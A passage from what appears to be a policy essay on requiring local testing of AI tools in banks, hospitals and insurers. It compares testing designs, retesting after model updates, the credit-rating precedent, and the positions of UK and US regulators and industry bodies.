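Another risk is that testing turns into paperwork. According to the American Banker article, committees and lists of approved tools can make it look as if a risk has been dealt with when it hasn't. A required test could do the same if the supervisor asked only whether the firm had a testing policy. It would be better for the supervisor to ask how many cases the firm tested, how it chose them, what limit it set beforehand and how many cases failed. An examiner could also pick 20 of the graded cases and have someone grade them again. Firms could still game such a test, but that would be harder than writing a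 policy.

Patients can die while a hospital tests a model that would have helped them. An alert that prevents one death a month would prevent three during a three-month trial, but the hospital needs the trial to find out whether the alert works. The first Epic sepsis model missed two thirds of cases at Michigan, so patients there would have gained little from an earlier launch. Hospitals can shorten the delay by running the model in silent mode while lawyers finish the contract and staff train.

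Unclear expectations cause delay too. In *How Actionability Can Build Trust in Generative AI*, Hsu, who headed the OCC as Acting Comptroller of the Currency until February 2025, calls regulatory uncertainty a barrier to adoption, especially when it concerns model-risk rules. He recommends that regulators focus on outcomes, which is different from requiring tests. A short, specific testing requirement could still reduce this uncertainty, because banks would know when they had tested enough.

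### Five designs

The designs below can be combined. They differ mainly in who pays and in what happens when the vendor changes the model.

| Design | Who pays | What the test covers | After a new model version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duties scaled to risk | The firm | A full local test for high-risk uses, little or nothing for low-risk ones | The firm retests high-risk uses |
| Shared testing centre | Vendors, firms or taxpayers | The product, on pooled records from several firms | The centre retests once for everyone |
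| Certified product and short local check | The vendor for the certificate, the firm for the check | General performance, then about 100 local cases | The vendor renews the certificate and the firm repeats its check |
| Staged release with monitoring | The firm, mostly in staff time | Real cases, with less supervision at each stage | The system goes back a stage |
| Disclosure to supervisors | The firm, plus the supervisor's analysts | Whatever the firm tested | The firm reports the new results |

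The most widely supported approach is to scale testing requirements to risk. *Bridging the Artificial Intelligence Translation Gap in Perioperative Pulmonary and Respiratory Complications*, which concerns AI for surgical patients, argues that validation should depend on the clinical consequences and scope of use, not on a universal minimum. It also argues that good results on a hospital's old records shouldn't automatically justify bedside use, and recommends silent testing as an intermediate step. Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, favours lighter oversight of low-risk uses in banks, as Campbell (2026) reports in *Bowman: Low-risk AI usage should get lighter regulatory touch*.

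Risk-based testing rules have a weakness, because firms usually classify their own systems and a low rating saves them money. A bank could call its complaints assistant low-risk because a handler makes the final decision, even if handlers rarely open the original complaint. Supervisors would therefore have to classify some uses as always high-risk, such as deciding on credit, cover or treatment, or summarising the evidence for such a decision.

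A shared centre is the only realistic way for small hospitals to test fairness. Ten of them could pool their records and reach 3,650 cases in a couple of months. But the average could conceal a product's failure at one hospital. If nine hospitals have an error rate of 4% and the tenth has 14%, the pooled rate is 5%. The centre would therefore have to report each hospital's results separately, and each hospital would still need its own short check. An industry body could run the centre, and an article in Open Banker suggests a similar role for self-regulatory organisations in governing AI at banks. However, if vendors paid for the centre, it would depend on the companies it tests.

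Staged release suits systems that act, such as an agent that pays refunds, because past cases can't show what happens when customers react to the system. Utah uses this approach for AI prescriptions. The FCA's AI Live Testing is similar but voluntary, and firms test with the regulator's involvement. The FCA (2025) planned two groups of about five to ten firms each and promised to publish an evaluation. According to QA Financial, the second group started testing in April 2026 and will continue until the end of the year, and the evaluation is due in the first quarter of 2027. The FCA presents the programme partly as a way out of "perpetual pilots", so it evidently believes supervised testing can speed up a launch. With so few firms, the programme can show which tests are practical but not what a testing requirement would cost the whole industry.

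If firms disclosed their test results, supervisors could see patterns that no single firm can. A bank that finds one odd failure in 100 cases may dismiss it, but a supervisor that sees the same failure at 40 banks has good reason to call the vendor. But firms that test harder will report more failures and look worse, so supervisors would need to judge the quality of each test before comparing results. Publishing the raw figures would probably encourage firms to run easy tests.

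For most products, the best combination is a certificate for whatever is the same in every deployment, a 100-case check for whatever is specific to one deployment, and a fuller test for named high-risk uses. The vendor then pays for the expensive general tests and can spread the cost over all its customers, while the firm using the product pays for the work that only it can do.

### When should an update trigger a new test?

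A firm should at least rerun its old test cases whenever it changes the model, instructions, filters or data sources. It should design a new test when the system gets a new group of users or a new power, such as permission to make payments, because the old cases no longer represent the system's work.

Rerunning the same cases gives a clearer comparison than testing each version on a separate sample. Suppose the old version got 23 of 460 cases wrong, or 5%. The new version fixes four of those errors but gets 18 other cases wrong, so it gets 37 wrong in total, or 8%. With two separate samples of 460 complaints, a difference of three points could easily be luck. But here only 22 results changed, and 18 of them got worse. If the two versions were equally good, a split at least that bad would happen about 0.2% of the time. The bank should keep the old version or find out what went wrong.

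A firm can test an updated model before using it only if it knows about the update and can delay it. Requiring firms to test would therefore be unfair unless vendors also had to give notice and keep the old version available. The Consumer Bankers Association's *The Mythos moment and what it means for banking* raises a related concern, that banks and their supervisors need to know how a new model from a major supplier would affect them.

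### The comparison with credit ratings

Before the 2008 crisis, US financial rules used a kind of public ranking, the credit rating, to determine, for example, which bonds a bank could buy. A credit rating is an agency's grade for how likely a borrower is to repay. Rating agencies, paid by the issuers, had given top grades to many mortgage securities that later lost heavily. In 2010 the Dodd-Frank Act required federal agencies to remove references to ratings from their rules and write their own standards of creditworthiness.

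Under the OCC's 2012 replacement rule, national banks are expected to judge for themselves whether a bond's issuer can meet its commitments. They may still consult ratings but shouldn't rely on them alone. Investors still write ratings into contracts, and three agencies still issue most of them. The new rules also didn't give small banks more analysts. State insurance supervisors tried something closer to a shared testing centre. Starting in 2009, the NAIC hired outside asset managers, first PIMCO and then BlackRock, to estimate losses on the mortgage securities that insurers held.

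This history suggests that telling firms to form their own view isn't enough. A firm without a practical method for doing so will probably rely on the public grade and write a justification for agreeing with it. The history also suggests that if a certificate completely replaced the local check, vendors would have a reason to look for the most lenient certifier, just as issuers could look for the most generous rating agency.

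The comparison with bond ratings fails in other respects. Financial and health regulators never wrote leaderboard ranks into their rules, so they have none to remove. A shared grade is reasonable in principle for a bond, because a bond defaults for all its owners at once, but the same AI model can work well at one hospital and badly at another. A bank also can't test in advance whether a bond will default, but it can quickly test an assistant on 460 old complaints. The case for buyers doing their own testing is therefore stronger for AI than it was for bonds.

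### Where MPs and UK regulators stand

In *Artificial intelligence in financial services* (January 2026), the Treasury Committee, a cross-party group of British MPs, accused the financial authorities of taking a "wait and see" approach that risked harm. The committee wanted the FCA to publish practical guidance by the end of 2026 on how existing rules apply to AI. It also recommended AI-specific stress tests and wanted the Treasury to designate major AI and cloud providers as critical third parties, which supervisors can oversee directly.

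None of these three measures would make a bank test its complaints assistant. The stress tests would examine how firms cope with a market shock driven by AI, and the critical third parties regime concerns disruption that could threaten the financial system. Neither would detect a model that is always available but writes bad summaries. The guidance came closest, since it could explain how much testing the existing rules imply.

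According to *Regulators reject AI “wait and see” criticism* (Wiles, 2026), all three authorities rejected the criticism in replies published in April and said that existing rules already apply to AI. Breeden (2026), the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, made the fullest case in *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*. She pointed to the Bank's model-risk principles, its survey and its meetings with firms. In October 2025 the Bank had discussed AI with risk chiefs from some of the largest firms, including how to rank models by importance, validate them independently and monitor them. She agreed that stress testing is valuable and said the Bank was already analysing AI scenarios. The Treasury expected to make its first decisions on critical third parties in 2026, according to Regulation Tomorrow (2026).

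The FCA published its guidance on 19 October. It covers vulnerable customers, the FCA's Consumer Duty (the requirement to aim for good outcomes for retail customers), accountability and operational resilience, according to LawFuel's *FCA Issues Guidance for Firms on Their Use of AI* (2026), an article from the law firm Latham & Watkins. Latham & Watkins expects closer supervision of AI and advises firms to have evidence ready. David Rundle, a partner at the law firm BCLP, said the findings reveal little about what the regulator expects, according to Investment Week's *BCLP lawyer David Rundle* (2026). In November the FCA reminded firms that they and their senior managers remain responsible when they use AI agents, as Professional Adviser's *FCA warning on agentic AI* (2026) reports.

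The authorities are right that UK firms already have duties, but a small insurer can't tell from a duty to produce good outcomes whether 50 test cases are enough. Only about half of the firms in the latest UK survey reported ongoing monitoring. The industry is divided on whether to ask for more detail. TheCityUK's *FCA review into the long-term impact of AI in retail financial services* reports that some of the trade body's members want non-binding worked examples, while others want clarification only where there is evidence of a problem.

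### Where bankers, hospitals and insurers stand

US bankers mostly prefer principles to a required test. The American Bankers Association welcomed the April guidance, which left out generative AI, saying it made room for responsible innovation. The Consumer Bankers Association thinks the existing frameworks still cover the right basic questions, including how banks test and monitor a model. Bowman, who supervises banks at the Federal Reserve, has said banks should decide for themselves how best to use new technology (Campbell, 2026, *Fed's Bowman: AI can expand credit access*).

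Krishan Kumar Sharma, a model-risk leader at Citi, proposed that banks classify both a generative AI system and each application built on it as models and formally validate them before deployment, according to *Do banks still need to validate GenAI models?*. This is close to a test in each deployment, and Sharma would have to help carry it out. In *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction*, Stanley (2026) argues that banks must face the risks even without definitive guidance.

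Hsu, a former supervisor, worries that uncertain rules slow adoption. Harker (2026), who led the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia until 2025, argues in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI* that examiners already have tools to make sure these systems operate safely. If he is right, supervisors could ask for local test results in ordinary inspections without a new law, although what firms had to provide would then depend on what each examiner chose to ask.

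In US healthcare, the Joint Commission and the Coalition for Health AI recommend local checks but keep them voluntary. Clinical researchers are pushing harder for local testing. In *Artificial Intelligence, in context*, McCradden, London and colleagues (2025) present an international collaboration that promotes local evaluation. *Development and Validation of Echocardiography Artificial Intelligence Models* describes growing calls for testing at each clinical site before deployment and regularly afterward. Hospitals would have to pay for these tests, which may explain why their own guidance is less strict.

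US insurers objected that the NAIC's draft questions about AI were too broad and repetitive. In Britain, the Personal Finance Society, a professional body for financial advisers within the Chartered Insurance Institute (CII), welcomed the Treasury Committee's report but said that good governance can deal with the risks without AI-specific regulation (CII, *PFS welcomes Treasury Select Committee’s report on AI in financial services*). A supervisor could accept that view and still require local tests as part of the governance that existing rules already demand.
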